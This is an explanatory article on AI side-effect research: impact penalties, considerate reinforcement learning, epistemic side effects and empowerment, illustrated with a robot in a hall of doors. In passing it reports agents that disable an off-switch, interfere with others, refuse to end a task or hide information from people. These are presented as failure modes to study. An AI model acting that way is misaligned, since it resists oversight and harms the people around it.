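# Protecting other agents' options and empowerment, and whether this amounts to respecting their boundaries

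## What are impact measures, empowerment and boundaries?

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI system's actions change what remains possible afterwards. Designers subtract it from the system's objective to favor less disruptive ways of doing the task. Early versions measured only what the AI itself could still do. Later researchers studied how the AI affects the options of the people and other agents around it, meaning the outcomes those agents can still bring about. Other researchers start from the boundaries that separate a living thing from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, and argue that an AI should respect them.

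Suppose a person is standing in a hall with three doors, which lead to a kitchen, an office and the street. An AI-controlled robot is moving boxes nearby. It can lock or open the doors, or tell the person that the street door is locked when it isn't. It can also interfere with the person directly, by gripping their arm or slipping a sedative into their coffee. Locking, lying and drugging can all leave the person in the hall, but they don't seem equally bad, or bad for the same reason.

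### Rewards, values and bits

Most work on impact measures belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor. In the hall, a state would record where the person, the robot and the boxes are and which doors are locked.

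A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows the policy. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the person earns a reward of 1 on reaching the street, and γ is 0.9. If they can arrive on their second step, standing in the hall has a value of 0.9. If the robot has locked the street door and the way round through the kitchen window takes six steps, the value drops to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With all three doors locked, it is 0. A Q-value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows the policy from then on.

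The other tool is mutual information, a measure from information theory of how many bits of information one variable gives you about another. Suppose the person picks with equal probability among the three doors and staying put. If every door opens, seeing where they are a moment later reveals which of the four options they picked, so the mutual information between choice and place is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every door is locked, they stay in the hall whatever they pick, so the mutual information is 0.

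### The side-effect problem

A side effect is a change an AI causes that its stated objective neither asks for nor rules out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding harmful side effects as the first of five research problems about accidents with machine learning. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. An objective about one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A robot working in a hall, for example, might lock the kitchen door because the door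 keeps swinging into its path.

Amodei and colleagues reasoned that such changes tend to be bad, and not just random, because the way things stand may already reflect what people want. But they described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on third parties: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A designer would really like an AI that understands the other agents around it and doesn't harm their interests. They judged practical systems of that sort to be a long way off, and the best-known methods of the next few years tried to limit side effects instead.

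### Penalising what the AI itself loses

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the general form of such a method. At every step the agent receives

reward(state, action) − β · d(new state; reference state)

where d measures how far the new state deviates from a reference state and β is the weight of the penalty. Because this is a trade-off and not a ban, the agent can still do irreversible things when the task needs them. Making an omelette earns enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs. Walking through a vase to save a few steps does not.

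The reference state is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes caused by anything else. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. With two of the three deviation measures tested, agents penalized for departing from the starting state took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

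The designer can instead compare the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. This stops the meddling, but the agent may then undo its own good work. Suppose it is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, where the vase would have smashed. It may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is smashed in the reference state. The designer can remove this incentive by comparing with inaction during only the latest step, but must then simulate the future to catch delayed effects.

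*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even the simulation can miss some delayed effects. In its example, a robot opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for opening the door, but once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. The paper therefore recommends going back to comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start.

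For the deviation itself, an obvious candidate is whether the agent can still get back to the reference state. This is too crude, because the penalty hits its maximum with the first irreversible act, and breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability looks at every state instead. It takes the drop in how reachable each state is, compared with the reference state, ignores any state that has become easier to reach, and averages:

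penalty = (1/N) · Σ max(R(reference; x) − R(current; x), 0), summed over all N states x

Here R(y; x) is the reachability of x from y. Without discounting, it is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from y to x.

If we describe the hall only by whether each of its three doors is locked, ignoring everyone's position, it has eight possible states. All three doors start unlocked, and the robot can lock them but not unlock them, so at first it can reach all eight states. Locking one door leaves four within reach, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Locking a second door raises it to 0.75, and locking the third raises it to 0.875. The cruder measure would give the full penalty of 1 from the first locked door onwards.

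Attainable utility preservation, which comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each, the agent estimates how well it could do after taking the action in question and after doing nothing, and the penalty adds up the differences:

penalty(state, action) = Σ |Qᵢ(state, action) − Qᵢ(state, do nothing)|

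The agent then maximises its task reward minus a weighted and rescaled version of this sum. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything a person cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, thirty at a time by default, and found that as few as five could be enough. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, hinders many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one, even without knowing which one that is.

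The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Gains are included because an agent that is about to be switched off can improve its prospects on almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In all five small gridworlds tested (grids of squares on which an agent moves), the version that planned ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings got the best outcome. A variant that counted only losses failed the off-switch test, as did relative reachability and a version of the method that learned without a model. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hold an agent back from changes people would welcome.

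The future-task method of 2020 replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete a possible later task in the same environment, with a goal drawn at random from all possible states. Breaking a vase reduces the bonus because the agent can no longer do tasks that involve putting flowers in it. On its own, the bonus would also reward the agent for taking food from a person who is eating, since tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a reference policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have done the task if it had followed the default until then. When each action has only one possible outcome, the credit for each task is the smaller of its value from the agent's actual state and its value from the state the default would have produced,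 and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability.

These experiments all took place in toy worlds, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty of the same form to agents built on language models. It replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers.

### Whose abilities count

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all measure the AI's own abilities. If the robot in the earlier example with eight door states has a key, it can undo any locking. Every state stays within its reach, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for locking all three doors is 0. The person has no key and is shut in. Discounting would produce some penalty, but it would reflect the robot's delay in unlocking the doors, not the person's confinement. The error can also go the other way, since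 a robot that drops its key down a drain may get a large penalty for losing access to many states even though the person loses nothing.

Changes in the AI's own abilities can be some guide to its effects on others, since a vase that a robot smashes is also useless to everyone else. In one of the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty kept the agent from bumping into a person pacing across its path, though no reward function mentioned people. But this was because a collision in that world removes the person from the grid, which changes what the agent itself can achieve later. The penalty treated the person the same way as the crate in a neighbouring test.

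*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a 2021 workshop paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, illustrates this weakness with a kitchen where one agent cooks and then a second agent, with different abilities, cooks after it. In one case, the first agent's cooking contaminates the kitchen with peanut. If it imagines itself as the next cook, it takes one step to clean, which would be enough for itself. But the next cook has an allergy and can't cook unless the kitchen is disinfected, which takes two steps. In another case, a tall agent returns the salt to the top shelf, and the shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. An agent that considered the next cook's actual abilities avoided both problems by taking two extra steps in the first case and one in the second. When the two cooks had the same abilities, it did no better than the agent that imagined itself as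 the next cook.

The researchers built these cases to show that the proxy can fail, so the cases don't show how often it does. The considerate agent also knew exactly what the next cook could do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the general form of a deviation measure could cover other agents, but that the explicit measures Krakovna's group proposed did not. Their own approach, considerate reinforcement learning, adds a weighted term for what others can expect to achieve afterwards.

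People can lose knowledge as well as access. If the robot lies about the street door, the person can still open it but no longer has a reason to try. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title to mean an AI's unintended effects on what others know and believe. It reports that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can be extended to some of these.

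### Empowerment and boundaries

Empowerment is one way to measure another agent's control without guessing what it wants. It is the mutual information from the earlier example, in bits, between an agent's actions and its later states, maximised over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with an agent locked in a small room, whose empowerment is low and would rise if it had a key. They considered penalising the AI's own empowerment, whereas here the aim is to protect that of the person in the hall. Looking one move ahead, the person has 2 bits with all the doors unlocked, about 1.58 with one locked, and none with all three locked. Empowerment doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit. Krakovna and colleagues observe that empowerment can also stay the same when one reachable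 state replaces another. If the robot bricks up the kitchen door and opens a new one to a broom cupboard, the person still has 2 bits but can no longer get into the kitchen.

A boundary is the part of a living system that approximately separates its inside from its environment and carries perception in and action out. A cell's boundary is its membrane. For the person in the hall, it is roughly their skin, sense organs and muscles. The sight of a door comes in through their eyes, and a step towards it goes out through their muscles. The separation is only approximate because heat and germs also get through skin. Formal definitions describe a boundary by how information flows. They call it infiltration when information from the environment reaches the system's inside or its actions without passing through perception.

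The robot can lock all three doors and reduce the person's one-step empowerment to zero without touching the person. The sedative in the coffee acts inside the person's body and doesn't affect the doors, though the person may be unable to walk through them. The lie reaches the person through their ears, as speech normally does. Is protecting other agents' options the same as respecting their boundaries, a part of it, or something else?

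## How does considerate reinforcement learning weigh what others can do?

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed considerate reinforcement learning to prevent side effects that impede other agents' future wellbeing or agency.

### The AI finishes, then others act

The method assumes that the AI acts first, until it reaches a terminal state and its task is over. The other agents then act, each following a fixed policy, so only the AI learns. The researchers chose this setup because they expect that an AI often won't be able to make people cooperate with it. In their main example, a robot cooks in a kitchen that university students share, and the students then use the kitchen in whatever condition the robot left it.

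The AI also needs some idea of what would be good for the others. The designer supplies a finite set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. These can belong to several people, or they can be several guesses about one person. The AI doesn't have to know how many people there are or exactly what they can do. It receives:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) on every step that doesn't end its task

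α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′) on the step that does

Here r₁ is the AI's ordinary reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, γ is the discount factor, and F(s′) scores how good the final state is for everyone else. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. The AI is indifferent to others when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own task reward when α₁ = 0.

Suppose the robot in the hall has locked the street door while moving boxes. Going back to unlock it takes two steps, and the robot loses 0.1 per step, so it would lose 0.2. As before, the person's value is 0.9 if the street door is open and about 0.59 if they have to use the kitchen window. If the robot doesn't discount its own rewards, unlocking the door adds 0.31 · α₂ to its total, so it will go back if α₂ is more than about 0.65.

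Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give three versions of F:

Expected return: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Worst case: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with P(V) > 0

Capped: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

The expected-return and worst-case versions also reward the AI for leaving people better off, while the capped version only penalizes it for leaving them worse off.

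To see how the three can disagree, suppose the robot's boxes are in the middle of the hall. The person loses 1 point for every step and is equally likely to want to go to the street or the kitchen. The robot can leave the boxes there, pile them up by the kitchen door or stack them against a wall.

| Where the boxes end up | Steps to the street | Steps to the kitchen | Expected return | Worst case | Capped |
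|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the hall (as at the start) | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| By the kitchen door | 1 | 8 | −4.5 | −8 | −7 |
| Against the wall | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −6 |

If moving the boxes lowers the robot's reward only slightly, the robot piles them by the kitchen door under the expected-return version, although someone who wants the kitchen then needs two more steps than before. Under the worst-case version, it stacks them against the wall. Under the capped version, the wall is no better than the middle of the hall, so the robot doesn't move the boxes.

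The worst-case version ignores how likely each value function is. This can help prevent rare disasters, but it can also let a single far-fetched guess about what people want determine what the AI does.

Even with the cap, the AI might cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note in an earlier draft of the paper. For example, the robot could block the person's way, which adds three steps to their route, and then spare them three steps by fetching their coat. Their value would be the same as at the start, so the robot would lose no reward. If a designer uses one value function for several people combined, a benefit to one of them can also cancel out a harm to another.

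The future-task method, which rewards an AI for remaining able to do later tasks itself, is a special case of the expected-return version. The two formulas are identical when there is no discounting, α₁ is 1, α₂ equals the weight on future tasks, and every value function measures how well the AI itself could do at reaching some goal state if it acted optimally. Considerate reinforcement learning also allows the value functions of people who have other abilities and may not act optimally. The capped version matches the future-task method with the starting state as its reference if each action has only one possible outcome. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other references, such as the default policy that Krakovna's group preferred, to future work.

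### An incentive never to finish

Because the AI receives the extra term only when it finishes, it may have a reason not to finish. Suppose a cooking robot loses 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays in the kitchen forever, its total is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If the next cook will need 20 steps to make a meal, their value is −20. With both caring coefficients at 1, the robot's final step brings it −1 + 0.9 · (−20) = −19. The robot therefore does better by never leaving, which prevents the next cook from starting.

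Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen with the expected-return version if there is no discounting, every step gives the AI a negative reward, and at least one policy is certain to finish. A policy that might never finish then has a value of minus infinity, while one that is certain to finish has a finite value, so an optimal policy always finishes. The proof doesn't cover an AI that discounts its rewards or can earn reward by continuing.

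### What the AI did in the kitchen and the craft world

The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values by trial and error. In the kitchen experiments, every action reduces the reward by 1, both caring coefficients are 1, and the AI uses the expected-return version. The table compares this AI with one that has no extra term and one that applies the same formula as if it were also the next cook. Each cell lists the extra steps the AI took, then the extra steps the next cook needed.

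| Task | No extra term | AI imagines itself as next cook | AI considers the actual next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, an AI with no extra term leaves the fridge open and ruins the remaining ingredients, though closing it takes only one step. Both cooks have the same abilities, so it is enough for the AI to imagine itself as the next cook. That isn't enough in Peanut, because of the next cook's allergy, or in Salt, because of the next cook's height. In Cookies, the AI doesn't need the oven but turns it on so that it will be hot when the next cook arrives. This takes the AI one step and saves the next cook two. With the capped version, the AI would have no reason to provide this unrequested benefit.

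A larger gridworld, modelled on the game Minecraft, shows the effect of changing the weight α₂. Two agents take turns making a box, and each has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. With α₂ = 0, the AI goes first and leaves with the key, so the other agent can't make its box. With a small positive weight, the AI returns the key on its way out and loses little or no reward by doing so. At high weights, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the other agent, even though Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues set an extra penalty of 12 for leaving wood there. This helps the other agent only a little and lowers the average reward of the two.

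This follows from the formula, because when both weights are 1 and there is no discounting, the AI maximises the sum of the two agents' rewards. With a higher weight on the other agent, the AI will take more than one extra step itself to save the other agent one, so the total reward can only stay the same or fall.

In a variant where both agents act at the same time, the AI gets a weighted share of the other agent's reward at every step. If the weight is below 1/90 (about 0.011), the AI keeps the key and scores −24, while the other agent can't finish and scores −123. Between 1/90 and 1, the AI takes one more step to return the key, and the scores are −25 and −33. The threshold is 1/90 because returning the key lowers the AI's score by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90. Above 1, the AI waits and lets the other agent use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25. The total is still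 −58, so raising the weight above 1 only moves 8 points from the AI to the other agent.

Another experiment compares the three versions of F. Six agents, one of them the AI, enter a grid one at a time, each from its own entrance, to play with a doll and leave it for the others. The AI's weight on the others is 10. With the expected-return version, the AI leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. With the worst-case version, it leaves the doll as close as possible to the furthest agent. With the capped version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would set back one of the six. An AI that imagines itself as the next player leaves the doll by its own entrance, and an AI with no extra term takes the doll away.

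### Different weights for different people

The formulas so far have one weight for everybody else. A designer can instead give each agent i its own caring coefficient αᵢ and its own set of possible value functions. The extra term on the final step becomes:

γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · (expected value of s′ for agent i)

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a world where three agents want to get to an exit and each step carries a penalty of 1. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to agent 2, who gets a penalty of 20 if anybody walks through it. The AI is agent 1, and it gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. If it gives agent 2 a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. If that weight is 1, it walks around. If the weight is 10, it takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence around the garden, and agent 3 then has to take the longer path too.

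The fence is worthwhile because it stops agent 3 from trampling the flowers. Each walk through the garden lowers agent 2's reward by 20, so at a weight of 10, preventing one is worth 200 to the AI. This easily outweighs building the fence and agent 3's few extra steps. At a weight of 1, preventing a walk would be worth only 20, which isn't enough. The fence becomes worthwhile somewhere above a weight of 2.5.

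So an AI can reduce one agent's options because it cares a lot about another. The AI closes off agent 3's path before agent 3 has done anything, even though it gives agent 3 the same weight as itself. You could defend the fence because agent 3 would have trampled someone else's flowers, but the formula doesn't account for who owns the garden or who has a right to cross it. The AI would also fence off a public path if agent 2 disliked seeing people on it and lost 20 each time.

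The researchers didn't try capping this formula for each agent. With such a cap, the AI would have no reason to build the fence. Agent 3 was going to walk through the garden anyway, so protecting the flowers would improve on the starting state and earn no reward, while agent 3's longer path would count as a loss. In this respect, the cap would bring the method closer to respecting boundaries.

Separate weights also let a designer decide how to treat people who are badly off. The designer could, for example, reward the AI only according to the expected return of whoever would be worst off. The same researchers returned to this idea in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), where pluralistic alignment means keeping an AI's behaviour in harmony with the diversity of human values. They suggest giving larger caring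 coefficients to people or groups with lower expected returns. They also suggest that each group's members could use a voting method to choose a shared value function. They didn't test either proposal.

### Counting what others can still start

A designer may not know how much people would gain from various outcomes but may know what they are able to do. Another version of the method therefore uses skills. In reinforcement learning, a skill consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states in which an agent can start it. The extra term on the AI's final step becomes:

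γ · α₂ · Σ P(skill) · (1 if someone can start the skill in s′, otherwise 0)

P(skill) is the probability that someone will try to use the skill next. If every skill is equally likely, the term is proportional to the number of skills people can still start. This version comes closest to counting options directly.

In the test of this version, five agents may later want to collect a package from a locked mail room. The AI has the only key and can leave it in one of three places. Two of the five agents can get into Room 1, four can get into Room 2, and all five can get into the common area. The AI loses 1 point per step, and Room 1 is the closest while the common area is the farthest. The AI leaves the key in Room 1 when α₂ = 1, in Room 2 when α₂ = 5, and in the common area when α₂ = 25.

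The weight determines how many extra steps the AI will take to raise the share. If we ignore discounting, at a weight of 5 it will take up to two extra steps to raise the share from 40% to 80%, but only one to raise it from 80% to 100%. At a weight of 25, it will take up to five for that last increase. The agent who can enter only the common area is the last to benefit because it is one of five and the only place it can reach is far away. An average gives little protection to a person with unusual needs unless the weight is high.

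Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a formula that counts each skill a person can start, weighted by its value to them. The formula only makes sense if these values are positive. If they are negative, as they are when every step has a reward of -1, a skill that someone can start adds a negative number, while a skill that nobody can start adds 0. The AI would then do better by blocking people's skills.

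### Where the value functions come from

In most of these experiments, the AI knew exactly what the other agents wanted and how they would act, and in the rest it had only a few possibilities to consider. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could get value functions by observing people, by simulation or by crowdsourcing, but they didn't try to solve this problem. They warn that an AI with the wrong value functions might cause more harm by trying to help. In Cookies, for example, an AI that was wrong about the next cook's plans would leave an oven on in an empty kitchen. They also propose testing a trained policy in simulations with varied surroundings as a safeguard.

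Even accurate value functions may not be comparable, because different people's rewards can be on very different scales and we can't learn from people's behaviour how to convert between them. In the garden, the AI multiplies agent 2's loss by agent 2's caring coefficient, so only the product matters. If the designer had recorded the loss as 200 instead of 20, a caring coefficient of 1 would have been enough for the AI to build the fence. A person who reports stronger feelings, or whose feelings the designer exaggerates, gets more consideration, and everyone else gets relatively less. Designers can try to correct for this by adjusting the caring coefficients, but the researchers acknowledge that the right values may be hard to find.

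The assumption that agents act in a strict order is another simplification. It fits a household robot that works while the residents are out, but most people and machines act at the same time. The version with simultaneous action drops this assumption, but the designer then has to supply the other agents' reward functions, and their policies are still fixed. Neither version can represent a person who starts avoiding the kitchen because of the robot.

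If a designer makes the caring coefficient for a person negative, the AI earns reward under the same formula by leaving that person worse off.

### Side effects on what people know

The value functions in these experiments assume that everyone can see the whole state of the world. People often can't, so Klassen and colleagues extended the method to epistemic side effects, which are effects on people's knowledge and beliefs. A belief has to be true to count as knowledge, so a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If a robot moves your keys from the table while you're out, you still believe they are there, but you no longer know where they are.

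An AI can cause false beliefs by saying something untrue, doing something that people misinterpret, or changing the world without anyone noticing. It can leave people ignorant by putting things where they don't know to find them. True beliefs can be harmful too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if open. It is open, but there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant corrects only his belief about the opening hours, he may go there and get infected.

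To include such effects, the researchers replace V(s) with V(h, s), where h is the history of what the person has observed. The state s determines how the world will respond to the person, and h determines what they will do. On its final step, the AI receives:

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · (expected value of V(h, s′))

Suppose the street door in the hall is unlocked, but the robot has told the person it is locked. A value function that depends only on the state still gives 0.9, because the state is the same as if the robot had said nothing. But the person now climbs out through the kitchen window, so V(h, s) is about 0.59, and the robot loses as much for lying as it would for locking the door.

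Klassen and colleagues tested this in another gridworld kitchen, where a robot cooks first and a human comes in later. The human can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. The robot's weight on the human is 4.01. The researchers compared this robot with one that has no extra term and one that takes the human into account but assumes the human can see everything.

In three of the experiments, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and can put them back in either. It doesn't know which the human will want. The robot with no extra term puts everything in the nearest cupboard. A human who wants the dishes then looks in the wrong cupboard first and loses 7, or fails if they only check one cupboard. The robot that assumes the human can see everything puts it all in the other cupboard, which would be closer for someone who knew where to look.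 A human who wants the utensils then loses 1. The robot that uses V(h, s) takes four more steps to put everything back where it was, and the human loses nothing.

In another experiment, the human can't see that the floor is wet, but there is a warning sign. If the robot knocks the sign over, the human slips and loses 10. The considerate robot takes two extra steps to go around the sign, while the other two robots knock it over. The robot that assumes the human can see everything has no reason to protect the sign, because it assumes the human will see the water.

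In the last experiment, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human will see the food, eat it without realising it has expired, and lose 8 in wasted time and sickness. Only the considerate robot closes the door. This protects the human by keeping them ignorant, and the formula gives the robot no reason to prefer telling them the truth. It penalises a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected return, and rewards one that raises it. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith point out in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* that a news app that aimed to keep its readers from getting upset might censor bad news.

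Klassen and colleagues see this as a reason to represent people's beliefs explicitly. A designer could then penalise false beliefs directly and also describe tasks in which a person's goal is to find something out. However, people's beliefs are hard to model because people forget things, hold contradictory beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions. Klassen and colleagues suggest asking a language model what people would believe in a given situation.

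The 2023 paper also applies the cap differently, averaging over the possible value functions before comparing the result with the starting state. In the earlier example with the boxes, piling them by the kitchen door has an average of −4.5, which is better than −6 at the start, so the robot would lose nothing. The 2022 formula gives −7 because it caps each possibility separately. Averaging first lets a possible benefit to someone who wants the street offset a possible loss to someone who wants the kitchen.

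### Estimating others' values from the AI's own

An AI could also estimate what is good for others from its own experience, so that nobody has to supply value functions. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had already tried this, three years before the considerate method. Their AI imagines trading places with another agent and uses its own Q-values to estimate how good the other's position is. It then combines the two with a selfishness weight β:

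β · (value for itself) + (1 − β) · (its own estimate of the value if they swapped places)

In one experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it survives, up to 500 steps. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive, because harming the cat removes the only danger in the room. In another experiment, a robot and a human collect batteries, and each extra battery is worth less to whoever takes it. Their shares were most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took less than the human.

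The method assumes that others like and dislike the same things as the AI. This is plausible for physical harm but not for much else. As Bussmann and colleagues note, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat doesn't. Their program also gave the robot the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see it. The method handles only one other agent at a time.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, use random reward functions instead of assuming shared goals. Their AI learns Q-values for a set of these functions, as in attainable utility preservation, and loses reward for actions that reduce these values for itself. It also imagines itself in the other agent's position, and gains or loses reward according to how its action would change the values in that position.

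The test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The AI earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, and if it walks into one it is stuck until the episode ends, which is how it learns that being in a vat is bad. In a layout where saving a trapped person requires a detour, an AI with only the task reward never saved them, and neither did one that also had the penalty for its own losses. With both added terms, the AI saved the person in 99.8% of episodes. When a vat with nobody inside stood in the way, it left the vat intact 99.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for an AI with only the task reward. An AI trained with Bussmann and colleagues' method smashed vats to save time, and generally rescued people only when they were close to its shortest path.

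Tong and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method doesn't need other agents' rewards. But the AI still learns its Q-values from what it can do itself, which brings back the problem from the Peanut kitchen. An AI that has never had an allergy couldn't learn that a trace of peanut stops the next cook. Considerate reinforcement learning can take the allergy into account only if someone tells the AI about it.

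The rescue also depends on rewarding the AI for making someone better off, because the person is already in the vat when the AI starts. With Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' capped version, the AI would earn nothing for freeing them, so an AI that is penalized slightly for each step would walk past. With the expected-return version and a high enough weight, the AI would smash the vat, but it would also build the garden fence.

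## How can an AI measure and increase someone else's empowerment?

Considerate reinforcement learning only works if someone supplies value functions for the people the AI affects. An AI can calculate a person's empowerment without a value function, because it doesn't have to know what the person wants, only what they can do and what would happen if they did it.

### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure because designers otherwise had to write and adjust a new utility function for every case. They treated the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions going in at one end and the resulting state coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

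empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all distributions p(A), of I(A; S_T)

I(A; S_T) = H(S_T) − H(S_T | A)

Here A is a sequence of T actions starting in state s, and S_T is the state afterwards. The entropy H(S_T) is how uncertain you are about S_T, in bits, before you know which actions the agent took. H(S_T | A) is how uncertain you still are once you know them.

If each action always has the same result, H(S_T | A) is 0, and the maximum is log₂ of the number of different outcomes. The agent reaches this maximum by making all the outcomes equally likely. With every door unlocked, the person in the hall has 2 bits, as before. Locking two doors leaves two outcomes, or 1 bit. Locking the first door reduces the person's empowerment by about 0.42 bits, the second by 0.58 and the third by 1, so losing the last way out reduces it the most. Relative reachability showed the opposite pattern in the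 example with eight door states, where locking the first door added 0.5 to the penalty and locking the third added only 0.125.

Unreliable options add less empowerment. Suppose all three doors are unlocked, but each one jams half the time and leaves the person in the hall. Their best distribution over actions is to try each door with probability 2/7 and stay put with probability 1/7. They end up in each room with probability 1/7 and in the hall with probability 4/7, which has an entropy of about 1.664 bits. But whenever they try a door, which happens 6/7 of the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will open. Their empowerment is therefore about 1.664 − 0.857, or 0.81 bits, which is less than the 1 bit they would have with a single door that always worked.

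The distribution p(A) is used only to find the maximum. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that it differs from the distribution that governs an agent's actual behavior. Someone who goes straight to the kitchen every day therefore has the same empowerment as someone who wanders around.

Measured empowerment depends on choices the designer makes, such as how far ahead to look. Over one move, the door to the street adds no more empowerment than the door to a cupboard, but over an hour it would add far more. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures empowerment per joule of energy, which also requires choosing a resolution, meaning how different two outcomes must be to count as two.

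Some evidence suggests that people care about their own empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, and did better when their empowerment was high.

### Assistance via Empowerment

By 2017, Salge and Polani had suggested that robots should keep people's empowerment high, as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a way of training assistants and tried it with real users. Their assistant receives:

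ordinary reward + c · (the human's empowerment in the current state)

The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the human's empowerment matters. This resembles considerate reinforcement learning with a caring coefficient of c, except that the extra term applies at every step and doesn't rely on a guess about what the human values.

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches what someone does to work out what they are trying to achieve. Du and colleagues compared the two in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated human, either in a corner or in the centre. The human always heads straight for a goal. The assistant can move blocks but can't see the goal. They ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the human hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table shows success rates and the average number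 of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Human in corner | Human in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every space a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises the human's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |

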